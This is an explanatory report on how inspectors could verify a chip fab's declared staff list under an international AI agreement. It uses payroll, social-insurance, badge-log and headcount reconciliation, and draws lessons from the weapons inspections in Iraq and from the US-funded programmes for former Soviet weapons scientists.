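# Verifying a chip fab's declared staff through payroll, social-insurance records and headcounts

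## The question and the records that could answer it

A fab, short for semiconductor fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Its machines lay thin films on a wafer, print patterns into them with light and etch away the unwanted parts, repeating this through hundreds of steps until the wafer carries many finished chips. Few fabs can make the best processors for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the number below 20 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

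That scarcity makes chip production an obvious place to limit AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, so a government that cannot get them cannot train one, even if its researchers know how. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds a draft treaty partly on this fact. Both documents come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Under the draft, monitors would follow each new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A council of member states could also cap yearly output, so that no state could build up production capacity and then leave the treaty.

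Chips from a secret fab would never enter this count. Scher and Thiergart expect lost AI chips to be difficult to find, because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. It would therefore be better to know early that nobody is building such a fab. Building one would require machinery that very few firms sell and people who had run it before. Written instructions leave out some of what keeps a production line working, and engineers learn much of that by fixing lines that have gone wrong. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and that a state would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art production at home without them.

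Inspectors who cannot search a whole country for a hidden chip fab might instead ask where the country's chip engineers are. An agreement could require each state to provide a staff list for every declared fab, meaning every fab it has reported and opened to inspectors. The list would give the name, job and work site of everyone employed there.

### The residual pool

Let Q be the number of people in a country with the skills to work in an advanced fab, and D the number whom declared jobs account for, at fabs or elsewhere. The residual pool R is the remainder:

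R = Q − D

Suppose, for illustration, that Q is 100,000 and D is 96,000. A secret fab could then draw on at most the 4,000 qualified people who remain.

The trouble is that D comes from the inspected state, the one whose declarations the inspectors are checking. If 3% of the declared names are false, 2,880 of the 96,000 people are not where the list puts them, and the true residual pool is 6,880. More generally, for a false share f:

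true R = Q − (1 − f)D = (Q − D) + fD

Padding distorts the remainder most when the declared staff appear to account for nearly everyone, because the error grows with D, which is then large relative to R. Here each percentage point of false names adds 960 people, or 24% of the declared remainder. If the state had declared only 60,000 people, the same 3% would have raised the remainder from 40,000 to 41,800, which would matter little.

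Whether 2,880 people is a lot depends on who they are. Scher and colleagues collected headcounts for the main AI hardware companies: 84,000 at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2025, 20,000 at its Chinese competitor SMIC in 2023, and about a million in all. They suspect that only a few thousand of that million may be crucial researchers. If so, 2,880 well-chosen engineers could matter a great deal. A state would choose the specialists its secret line lacked, so inspectors would do better to run the subtraction separately for each scarce skill than to rely on one national total.

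Even a correct R is only an upper limit on the number of experienced people who could be working at a secret fab. Some of the people in it have retired, moved abroad or gone into banking. A residual pool of 6,880 is therefore no evidence that a secret fab exists, though a pool of 50 would make one implausible. The limit could also become less informative over time if fabs come to need fewer experienced people. Scher and Thiergart worry that highly capable AI systems might open other routes to making chips, and such systems could presumably also do the work of some of the engineers a secret fab would otherwise need.

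### Three ways for a staff list to be wrong

A ghost employee is a name on the staff list or payroll with no person doing the job, either because the person does not exist or because they never come to work. Invented engineers distort the subtraction if inspectors have only an estimate of Q, because each one cancels out a real engineer. If inspectors have Q as a list of names, perhaps drawn from university and employment records, an invented engineer stands out because the name is not on the list, unless the state has also forged a degree and a career.

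A diverted worker is a real person, listed at a declared fab, who does some or all of their work somewhere else. This is the harder case, because the name matches every list of real engineers that an inspector could obtain. In the example above, 5,760 engineers who each spent half their week at a secret site would supply as much labour as 2,880 full-time ones, and each would still have a desk, a locker and colleagues at the declared fab.

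An unlisted worker works at a site but is missing from its staff list. This shifts the sum in the opposite direction, because the person stays in the residual pool despite working in a declared fab. Many such gaps would be innocent. Under labour dispatch, an agency is the legal employer of people who work at another firm's site, and that site's personnel office may leave them off its list. But many harmless gaps make harmful ones harder to spot, such as an unlisted crew running production that the fab has not declared.

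### The records and who controls them

Reconciliation means comparing two or more records of the same workforce person by person and explaining every mismatch. The staff list could be checked against four other records, each of which would reveal some mismatches but not others.

| Record | Who controls it | Sign of a ghost employee | Sign of a diverted worker | Sign of an unlisted worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
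| Payroll and bank transfers | The fab or a dispatch agency; banks | Missing pay, or several names paid into one account | Usually none, since the pay continues | Pay to a name not on the list |
| Social-insurance registry | The inspected state | No earlier career, or a different employer | Possibly a second employer | Contributions from the fab for a name not on the list |
| Badge log | The fab | No entries | Few or short visits | Entries by someone not on the list |
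| Headcount | The inspectors | Nobody to match the name | Absence, unless the worker comes back for the day | A person with no line on the list |

Payroll shows what an employer owes each person, and a bank transfer shows that the money reached an account, but neither shows that anyone did any work. In ordinary payroll fraud, the fraudster wants the money, so investigators can trace it to whoever collects it. A state that pads a staff list does not want the money back and can let it go to real people with real accounts, so tracing the payments is much less useful.

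The social-insurance registry is the government's record of who is covered for pensions, health care and similar benefits, and of which employer pays. Long contribution histories make it harder to forge. A 45-year-old engineer should have about twenty years of contributions, mostly from before any agreement existed, and a forger would have to fabricate those years. Workers also want their entries to be right because their pensions depend on them. But the registry lists each worker's legal employer, and the worker may be based at another company's site.

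A badge log records when each staff card is used to enter or leave a building or a restricted area, such as the cleanroom where the wafers are. It is the most direct evidence on whether workers have been diverted. An engineer who draws full pay but enters the cleanroom only four times in three months may be working elsewhere, or may have an office job at the fab. The log can also be falsified, because a colleague can carry a second card through the gate and the fab's own security staff, who keep the file, could alter it.

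The headcount, a physical count or identity check of the people present, is the only one of these records that inspectors produce themselves. It also covers the least. Fabs run day and night, so with four rotating crews a count at any one hour would find about a quarter of the shift workers. A state with a week's notice could also bring its diverted workers back before the count.

The inspected state therefore controls, directly or through the owner, every record except the headcount, which covers a single day. A company auditor can often check a firm's books against tax office records, but here the tax office may be part of the deception. Reconciling the records can still make lying harder. For each invented engineer, the state needs a payroll line, a bank account, two decades of contributions, a plausible pattern of door entries and a person to present on the day of the count, and it would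 have to do this for 2,880 engineers without a mistake. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, plan for a state that will cheat only as far as it expects to get away with it. Against such a state, a check can work without being forgery-proof, provided that inspectors sample enough names to find a mistake (the worked example later includes the sampling arithmetic).

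### What AI-verification proposals say about people

The proposals published so far rely mostly on what people can tell inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI computing. Three are technical, and the other three use the workforce: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These last three have precedents and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues judge their effectiveness unclear, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of a project's accomplices, and interviews depend on how well accomplices lie.

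Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about interviews. A state can usually keep people who know of a violation away from interviewers and ensure that those who remain are loyal. They think interviews would work well only where the stakes are low, and that no state would accept a robust version in a high-stakes setting. Both assessments concern what a witness knows about a violation, but a staff list can be checked by asking about ordinary facts. An operator who knows nothing about a secret fab still knows who works at the next machine. If inspectors asked a shift crew to name its members and compared the answers with the list, a state defending a false list would have to brief hundreds of ordinary employees.

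Scher and Thiergart propose inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs, with human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. These would confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. A separate entry, "tracking of relevant personnel", covers the experts whom a covert national project would need, but there they write only that various measures could confirm that these people are not contributing to one.

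The draft treaty comes closest to providing a legal basis for checking staff records. Among the tools for verifying its limits on research, Scher and colleagues include "monitoring of the employment status of researchers" who have worked on restricted topics or work on neighbouring ones, and their list of restricted research includes advances in fabricating AI chips. Their commentary adds that states could extend monitoring to the engineers who design and manufacture chips, if they were willing to bear the extra cost. A cheaper option would be to monitor the companies, since the industry's many dependencies would make it hard for a small rogue group to set up a fab alone. That argument is sound for a small group but much weaker for a government, which can order several companies to release people at once. The treaty's article on chip production leaves monitoring methods to an annex that has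 not yet been written.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) has the longest list, with 28 mechanisms, several of which relate to employment records. Intelligence agencies could use financial data to detect hiring. High-risk organisations could keep auditable records and hand over selected ones on request, which Scher considers easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. Scher also includes badge logs, which companies use to catch employees with a secret second job, a case much like that of a diverted worker. Badge logs are part of controlled work environments, the last of twelve mechanisms for declared organisations in a list sorted by priority. The entry on chip fabrication covers the chips' performance and does not mention who makes them.

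None of these three MIRI documents specifies checking a staff list against a payroll or a social-insurance registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, likewise lists "researcher employment monitoring" among the means of finding hidden facilities. The proposals thus share the idea of watching where experts work, but they don't specify which records to use, who supplies them, or what counts as a discrepancy.

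### The completeness objection

The strongest case against trying comes from an appendix to the Oxford report. Harack and colleagues consider agreements that would put verifiable controls on personnel, such as background checks, limits on travel and a ban on holding a second job. They call verification of such controls "an extremely difficult problem" in general, because a state can influence its people in many ways and cannot prove that it is not using one of them. It might document a management system in detail and then steer the same employees through threats or loyalty tests. The state can easily provide information, but it would struggle to show that the information is complete. Continuous surveillance by AI would not help, because the state would still have to prove that the people under surveillance were the only ones able to break the agreement. Harack and colleagues conclude that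 the effort may be better spent on hardware, since it is easier to account for all cutting-edge AI hardware than for every person who could know a fact.

For a fab, the objection is that a state could provide an accurate staff list for every declared site and still have a team that appears on none of the lists.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic elsewhere in the same report. They observe that a state can show inspectors its declared objects, sites and people without much conceptual difficulty, and that the hard part is proving that it has no undeclared ones. But when an input exists in a known and finite quantity, the more of it declared activities use, the less remains for undeclared ones. Their main example is computing power. A footnote on possible secret chip production adds that the more money and human capital a country puts into known chip production, the less it has for secret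 production. They claim only that some approximate estimate may be possible.

The two passages are compatible because they concern different claims. The appendix is about proving that there is no hidden team or hidden pressure, and a staff list can prove neither. The footnote is about how large a hidden team could be, and a list is useful for that. Scher and Thiergart can rate tracking relevant personnel as highly feasible within a year because collecting the names is feasible, even though the names can't prove that nobody is hidden. They hold this rating with low confidence. It means that no major technological hurdle stands in the way, and it assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks.

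For chips, the reply already yields numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from 20.2 million AI chips produced, traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and expects that further tracing would cut the remaining 4.5 million to about a million. That figure is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because a million chips would fill ten facilities of 100,000 each, and the survey already considers one facility of that size difficult to conceal.

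This calculation is less reliable for people than for chips, which a handful of factories make and count. Engineers come from universities, foreign employers and neighbouring industries, and a chemist can become a useful process engineer in a few years, so Q is an estimate that keeps changing. In the illustrative case, an error of 5% either way in Q puts the residual pool anywhere between minus 1,000 and 9,000, a range much wider than the 2,880 false names. An inspector whose estimate of Q is this rough gains little from perfecting D.

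Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by starting from named people instead of a national total. Everyone who held a technical job at a declared fab in the ten years before an agreement forms a closed group, whose members could be identified from old contribution records. Inspectors could then ask where each of them works now, without estimating Q. This method would miss people trained in secret afterwards and anyone the state had removed from the records beforehand, and inspectors in Iraq did have to work with incomplete lists of names. But the first crew of a secret fab would need experience, and most people with recent experience of an advanced line got it at a fab that is now declared. For those people, at least, the completeness objection depends on the quality of the old records.

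### Transparency against security

A state could have honest reasons to refuse these checks. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need information to confirm compliance, but the same information may expose the state to its rivals. The severity of this conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it goes beyond what the check requires, and how much the rivals have already discovered. They note that claims about the detailed activities of key personnel raise this problem, much as claims about the locations of military hardware do.

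A fab's staff list is sensitive because competitors could use it to recruit engineers, and foreign intelligence services could use it to find people to approach, sorted by speciality. Payroll data would also show which of them are badly paid. The number of engineers assigned to each process step might hint at where the fab is struggling. Part of the list is already public, though, because many engineers have put their names on patents, papers and professional profiles.

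The records differ in how much they reveal beyond what inspectors are trying to verify. A registry check can in principle return only a yes or no for each name, and methods exist for comparing two lists without revealing the names on them. A badge log is far more intrusive because it traces a person's movements hour by hour. It is also the most informative record about diverted workers, so inspectors need the same file that the state has a security interest in protecting.

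Qualified people in classified work are an even harder problem. Harack and colleagues expect civilian organisations to tolerate disclosures of location that militaries would not, and some chip engineers work for militaries. If 1,500 of the illustrative 4,000 design electronics for missiles, a state that fully complies with the agreement will still decline to name them, and inspectors will be unable to distinguish them from the staff of a secret fab.

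## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: staff files and name lists in weapons inspections

In 1991, weapons inspectors in Iraq seized staff records from the offices of a nuclear programme that the government denied having. In 2002, they asked for and received a government list of people who had worked on secret weapons, which they could compare with thousands of names they already held. These are the closest precedents in arms control for testing a fab's staff list, and they involve a state that obstructed inspectors for years.

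In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations (UN) Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. The IAEA started with little information. Leslie Thorne, who led one of its teams, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that its inspectors had previously visited one research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year and seen little more than a quarter of the site.

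Iraq's declarations did not supply the missing information. Its 27 April declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium-processing plant. It left out the factories for enriching uranium and the sites for designing and building a bomb, according to IAEA reports that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compiled in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

### The files taken in September 1991

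The IAEA's sixth team arrived on 22 September under David Kay, an American. Acting on intelligence, it entered two buildings in central Baghdad that Iraq had secretly used to develop nuclear weapons. They included the headquarters of Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3), the code name for a large part of the programme. Because of a security lapse, many documents were still inside.

On 23 September Iraqi forces took most of these documents back from the inspectors and kept them for about six hours. According to Iraq's later account, which FAS reproduces from an IAEA report, officials used the time to catalogue the papers and remove everything about PC-3's Group 4. That group worked on weaponisation, turning nuclear material into a usable bomb.

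When the inspectors refused to give up a second set of documents, Iraq stopped them from leaving the car park with it. The team spent the four-day standoff in a bus and six cars. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that Iraq wanted every record catalogued to prevent later disputes about which ones the inspectors had taken and what was in them. The UN agreed to provide an inventory. Iraq released the team with its documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action, according to the UN's chronology, *UNSCOM*.

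Personnel files were a separate grievance within this dispute. In its *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, sent on the day the standoff began, Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical personnel. Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, gave more detail in a letter that the UN circulated in Spanish as *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991). He wrote that Kay had insisted on information about the private and family lives of employees of companies under the industry ministry and of organisations linked to the atomic energy authority, and had asked for the names of those who wrote scientific, technical and management reports. In December Iraq's envoy to the IAEA repeated the charge in a *Letter of 5 December 1991 to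 the Director General* (1992), adding that the files contained private data about the staff and their families.

All these descriptions come from the government that objected to the copying. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, answered the December letter but addressed only the envoy's main complaint, an award to Kay, and did not mention the files.

The team seized payroll records along with other documents. Thorne writes that organisation charts and payrolls showed the programme "to be large, well-organized, and well-funded". Thorne does not give the number of employees there or connect the payrolls with the personal files in Iraq's complaint, but the sentence does establish that inspectors once used pay records to judge the size of a hidden technical workforce.

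The inspectors needed other papers to establish the programme's purpose. A progress report described work on firing systems and on an initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb, along with calculations for an implosion design. Other documents showed that Al Atheer, which Iraq had described as a materials centre, was meant to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Iraq admitted to weaponisation research on 14 October and to Al Atheer's role a week later. Inspectors could not have learned from a payroll whether a metallurgist was shaping bomb parts or machine parts. Similarly, a fab's payroll can show that 300 people work in its etching department, but not which chips they make.

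The seized payrolls were probably more reliable than anything Iraq would have prepared for inspectors, because PC-3's administrators needed them to pay people correctly. A fab's payroll from before an agreement would have the same advantage. But the six hours in September 1991 show how quickly a state can edit records once it knows which ones matter. If Iraq had removed only Group 4's pay sheets, the remaining sheets would still have added up, and inspectors would have needed the organisation chart to notice the missing group.

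A fab keeps its payroll in a database, so inspectors could detect later edits by recording a digital fingerprint of the whole file on the first day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one entry would produce a different code. Inspectors could record it without reading any names, but it would not reveal edits made before they arrived.

### Iraq's objections to the copying

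Hussein said that collecting personal information violated human rights and endangered the lives of staff and their families. He accused Kay of working for American intelligence and pointed out that 27 of the team's 44 members were Americans. He claimed that Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, had told reporters that Kay sent information about the documents to Washington before it reached the UN.

Iraq's concern about the names was reasonable, even though it had strong reasons to discredit Kay and the same letter suggested that inspectors had planted documents in the buildings. A hostile government with a list of a country's weapons scientists could recruit them, threaten them or have them killed. The risk depends on who gets the copies, and an inspected state is unlikely to trust assurances about that if inspectors on loan from rival governments can take files home. For a fab, inspectors could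 read the personnel files in a room on site and leave with only the list of mismatches.

Hussein wrote that Iraq would recognise only the documents listed in an Iraqi letter of 23 September and those inventoried on 30 September. Iraq could then disown any other document, but the inspectors had a fixed set of papers that Iraq could not easily call forgeries. Inspectors who copied a fab's staff records without an agreed inventory would have trouble proving later that an embarrassing page was genuine.

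### Monitoring the same people at work, 1992 to 1998

By the end of 1992 the IAEA had destroyed or removed most of the equipment it knew about, and it began watching for any restart of Iraq's nuclear program. It phased in its monitoring plan between November 1992 and August 1994. Inspectors made unannounced visits to known sites and to sites they had never visited. They also sampled air, water and surfaces, examined records and interviewed people in their workplaces.

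Between April and October 1997 the IAEA carried out 250 inspections at about 90 sites in Iraq, most of them without warning, according to the UN report *Note du Secrétaire général* (1997). Eleven of the sites were new to the inspectors, and the total number of inspections since monitoring began had passed 1,000. Some of the sites had the means to do weapons work but showed no sign of it. None of the 250 inspections found any indication of banned equipment, materials or activities.

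An unannounced visit followed by an interview at the workbench is a good test for a diverted worker, because the state has no time to bring the person back. If an engineer spends half of each week at a secret site and inspectors ask for that engineer by name on three random working days, the chance that the engineer is present all three times is one in eight. The IAEA could have done this at its 1997 pace, which averaged just under three inspections per site in six months, but inspectors would have needed a list of names. The IAEA's non-exhaustive list of its techniques includes interviews but no headcount or roll call.

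Iraq's declarations gave less detail about staff than a staff list would. At the IAEA's request, Iraq expanded its declarations for both halves of 1997 to describe certain design, research or production sites in more detail. The declaration for the second half of the year covered each site's organisational structure, key managers, budgets, products, main customers, technical reports and plans for 1998, according to FAS, which drew on the IAEA's account. Inspectors could use this to check whether a department's budget was plausible for what it produced, and a department with generous funding and few products would deserve a visit. But engineers below the managers could leave for other work without making anything in the declaration false.

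The IAEA also sought official documents on how Iraq had dismantled PC-3 and reassigned its facilities and resources, reasoning that they must exist. It wanted to establish that Iraq had abandoned the programme and not merely interrupted it. Iraq supplied some documents, including orders that defined the tasks of various facilities after PC-3 was dissolved. Such records can show that a laboratory has a new civilian purpose, but not where each of its former employees went.

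The same talks showed why inspectors should withhold some evidence until they have heard an answer. Iraqi officials first said that the intelligence service had played no part in secret purchasing. When the IAEA showed them documents proving otherwise, they agreed to look into it and later explained that the role had been so small that everyone had forgotten it.

By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still physically produce a meaningful amount of weapon-usable nuclear material. But Iraq still had what the agency called a "cadre of well-educated, highly experienced personnel" from the clandestine programme. Destroying buildings would not take away these people's ability to do weapons work, and neither would paying them to do other work, as Western governments were doing with former Soviet weapons scientists.

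The agency also warned that finding "no indication" of banned activity did not establish its "non-existence", because Iraq might have duplicate facilities or activities that inspectors had not identified. This is the completeness objection again, and the agency raised it after carrying out more than 1,000 monitoring inspections in the country. The cadre was Iraq's residual pool, in the sense used earlier.

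### The list of December 2002

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation and gave inspectors the right to request the names of weapons personnel. Blix now headed UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). On 12 December he asked Iraq for the names of everyone currently or formerly associated with any aspect of its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

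Iraq delivered more than 500 names on 28 December, according to a press statement published by the IAEA (2002). On 9 January, Blix told the Security Council that 117 were from the chemical programme, 120 from the biological and 156 from the missile programme (*Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, 2003). These add up to 393, so the other hundred or more were presumably nuclear staff, who were the IAEA's responsibility.

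Blix called the list "an inadequate response". It left out people whom Iraq had named in earlier declarations, and many others whom inspectors knew from UNSCOM's interviews and from Iraqi documents. In his speech *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, he said Iraq had provided roughly 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while UNSCOM had collected more than 3,500 from interviews, documents and other sources. By then Iraq had promised to supplement its list and had added about 80 names.

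Blix and his Iraqi counterparts described the list's purpose in similar terms. Blix said that Iraq could lend some support to its claim that the banned programmes had ended by showing that people from them had moved to permitted work. Husam Amin, director of the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, had told a press conference on 2 January that the lists were meant to ensure that the scientists worked at sites unrelated to their old specialities and to banned activities. He said the second aim was to interview some of them about supposed gaps in Iraq's account (Ridolfo 2003, in *Iraq Report*, citing Al-Jazeera's coverage).

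Despite agreement on the purpose of the name lists, Saddam Hussein included the collection of scientists' names among activities he called mostly or purely intelligence work in a speech broadcast on 6 January. Blix rejected such charges three days later, saying he wanted to verify that people with dual-use skills were "in peaceful employment".

Interviews could have made up for some of the missing names, but they produced little. By 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and all had refused to speak except at Amin's office or with an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested that they may have wanted proof that they had said nothing their government would dislike. The refusals therefore revealed little about what they knew.

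The wording of the request may have contributed to the shortfall. "Associated with some aspect" of a weapons programme could mean a few hundred senior scientists or every technician and purchasing clerk. Blix did not break down the 3,500 names by job, so some of the difference may reflect an honest disagreement between Iraq and the inspectors about whom to count. That cannot explain why Iraq left out people it had named before. A fab agreement could avoid the ambiguity with a rule that a computer can apply, such as listing everyone who held a cleanroom pass on a given date.

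### Testing a list against independent names

UNMOVIC's comparison can be turned into a measurement. Suppose inspectors have n names from their own sources, all of which belong on the state's list, and find m of them there. The share of their names that the state included is its coverage:

c = m / n

Blix gave the lengths of the two lists but not their overlap. With the additions, Iraq's list for the three programmes had about 480 names, so it could have included at most about 14% of the 3,500 known people, and at least 3,000 were missing.

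If the two lists are independent and all the names on them are genuine, the overlap also gives an estimate of the whole workforce, including people on neither list. Let L be the length of the state's list:

estimated total = L / c = L × n / m

Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. If 400 of Iraq's 480 names had also been on the inspectors' list of 3,500, the estimate would have been 4,200 people, including about 620 on neither list.

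Independence is a strong assumption, though. Prominent scientists are likely to appear on both lists because they sign reports, attend meetings and get interviewed, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Deliberate evasion is a worse problem, because a state that knows which names the inspectors hold can declare all of them and leave out its secret team, and coverage will then look like 100%.

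Iraq could have done some of this, because its officials had attended some of UNSCOM's interviews and it had its own earlier declarations. But it did not even list the names it had already supplied, which fits Blix's impression that it had made no serious effort. A more careful state would do better, so inspectors should gather names from sources the state cannot see and keep them secret until the list arrives. For a fab, these sources could include foreign suppliers' records of the engineers they trained, or former colleagues who have moved abroad.

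The test also detects only missing names. Iraq had been asked to name people who might reveal past weapons work, so it could gain by leaving them out. A state listing its current fab staff gains more by adding names. A sample of independently known engineers would not expose these ghost employees. To find them, inspectors have to start with names on the state's list and look for the people.

Omissions do matter for the closed group of past fab staff suggested earlier, because inspectors will never ask about the present job of an engineer who is missing from that roster. Suppose the roster has 20,000 names, and inspectors find on it 190 of the 200 people they have independently identified as past staff. Coverage is then 95%, and the roster is probably missing about 1,050 people. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 550 to 2,000. Who the ten missing people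 are may be more informative than the estimate. If eight of them specialised in the same scarce process, inspectors should suspect deliberate removal, but if all ten left in the same month, the cause might be a lost file.

### What investigators found after the invasion

After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. It had a staff of about 1,400, according to openDemocracy, many more than UNSCOM or UNMOVIC ever had, and it no longer faced a government that could refuse access. It found neither a revived nuclear weapons programme nor stockpiles of newly made chemical or biological weapons.

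In its final report, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged that, until the invasion, Iraq had kept the expertise and equipment needed for research and development on biological agents. Much like the IAEA's 1998 remark about the nuclear cadre, this finding is about capability and does not mean that the old teams had re-formed. The absence of a revived nuclear programme is strong evidence that nothing on the scale of PC-3 had re-formed.

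The 3,000 missing names were therefore not a hidden workforce, and Blix did not take them for one. He told the Security Council on 9 January that he was not asserting that banned items or activities existed, and he treated the short list as a failure to provide evidence.

A short list is weaker evidence of a secret programme the more often innocent states submit one. Suppose a state with a secret programme would submit a short list 90% of the time, and a state without one would do so 60% of the time, out of pride, poor record-keeping or fear of foreign intelligence. The list then multiplies the odds of a secret programme by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An inspector who had put the probability of a secret programme at 10% should raise it to about 14%, and one who had put it at 50% should raise it to 60%. Neither figure would justify accusing a state of running a secret fab, let alone attacking it.

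Following up the missing people would have been more informative. UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors in January 2003, or roughly one for every 30 missing names. Finding a large, random sample of the missing people in ordinary civilian jobs would have been real evidence against a revived programme, even though Iraq's list was poor.

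## Former Soviet weapons scientists paid for civilian work

The United States and its partners paid thousands of weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union to do civilian research, so they had the scientists' names, bank details and time sheets. Inspectors in Iraq, over roughly the same years, lacked most of the names. But the United States and its partners did not know what the scientists did on days the payments did not cover. Inspectors would have the same problem with a diverted worker at a declared fab.

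After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost income or work, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding research in 1994 on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. A sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later. Also in 1994, the US Department of Energy started the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention programme, which paired former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories and, later, with companies that might turn the research into private-sector jobs.

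Most of the public evidence on how well these programmes kept track of people comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), the two science centres paid a senior weapons scientist $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. By the end of 2000, the United States had funded 590 projects through the centres, employing about 9,700 senior scientists. Estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists in 1991 ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the projects had reached somewhere between 13% and 32% of them.

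### What each check could establish

A science-centre project began with a proposal that named its participants. The scientists' government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior participants had weapons expertise. The US State Department, which chose projects for US funding, could not verify that expertise independently. It also saw only the scientists whose governments allowed them to apply. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach their staff.

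During a project, participants filled in time sheets, and their institute sent the centre quarterly financial and technical reports. At least once per project, centre staff spent a day at the institute comparing the time sheets with the financial reports, looking at prototypes and test results, and interviewing individual scientists in confidence. Matching a time sheet to a financial report shows only that the scientist and the institute claimed the same number of days. The interviews and test results were better evidence that someone had done the work. Centre staff also had informal contact with the teams about once a week, and each American-funded project had a Western collaborator who might notice if a key scientist was missing.

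The Moscow centre paid most of its grants straight into participants' bank accounts, whereas the Energy Department paid the institutes until late 1999 and left them to pay their staff. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2000), officials did not track how the institutes spent the money. Three large nuclear institutes reported in a survey that income tax and payroll deductions, including pension and medical contributions, took 53% to 76% of what the programme had intended for salaries.

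An earlier review, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), found that 37% of the $63.5 million in Energy Department spending it examined reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. The amount that scientists received was unknown, and officials could not always say how many scientists they were supporting. The review covered 79 projects and 15 Russian defence institutes, according to Internet Scout's notice of its release, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

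The Energy Department then hired an American foundation to pay participants directly and tax-free. This made it much harder for an institute to invent participants and keep their wages. But because the payments bypassed Russian payroll deductions, they presumably left no trace in the pension records, which may therefore have shown the weapons institute as a scientist's only employer.

Financial audits came last, and the Pentagon's contract auditors carried out 84 of them for the State Department in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts took part in 44. The auditors examined time sheets, interviewed selected scientists and checked whether the people working on the project were those named in its work plan. The experts read laboratory logbooks to judge whether the results were in proportion to the days of work claimed.

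These audits found that some scientists had charged the number of days in the project's budget instead of the number they had worked. They usually said they had worked more, and for many projects the technical experts agreed that they had probably under-reported. At one Russian institute, though, some scientists on two projects could not show that they had worked the days they charged, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute had resolved the matter. The worst violation officials at the Kyiv centre could recall was by a scientist who billed for time spent in hospital and later paid the money back.

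A time sheet that matches the plan exactly is therefore a reason to look more closely, whether at a fab or a research institute. But all of these discoveries concerned days that someone had billed. The institutes also had 20 to 35 days' notice of each visit, and American officials told GAO that this gave scientists a chance to cover up shortcomings. The IAEA's visits in Iraq were unannounced, which left no time to prepare.

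### Participants without a weapons background

Congress responded to the 1999 review by barring the Energy Department from paying people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. The department began classifying weapons experience, and participants had to declare their background before they were paid. The director of their institute and then the responsible ministry certified the declaration.

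GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) showed that, eight years later, the programme was still paying many people who claimed no weapons experience. Auditors selected 207 of its 929 projects and obtained or reconstructed payment records for 97. Of the 6,453 participants in those records, 3,472, or 54%, had claimed no weapons experience, and they had received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's guidance required at least 60% of the participants in each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

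The 54% figure is based on declarations, so it may overstate the share of people who had no weapons background. Russian scientists had reasons not to disclose one. Their government refused to provide résumés, and three American laboratory officials believed Russian law barred them from even asking. When auditors concluded in 2005 that 90% of the participants in one project lacked weapons experience, the laboratory in charge replied that the auditors were "just plain wrong" and that the scientists had orders not to discuss their past. GAO was unconvinced, because payment records showed that the project leader and others had been free to declare a weapons background to the foundation that paid them.

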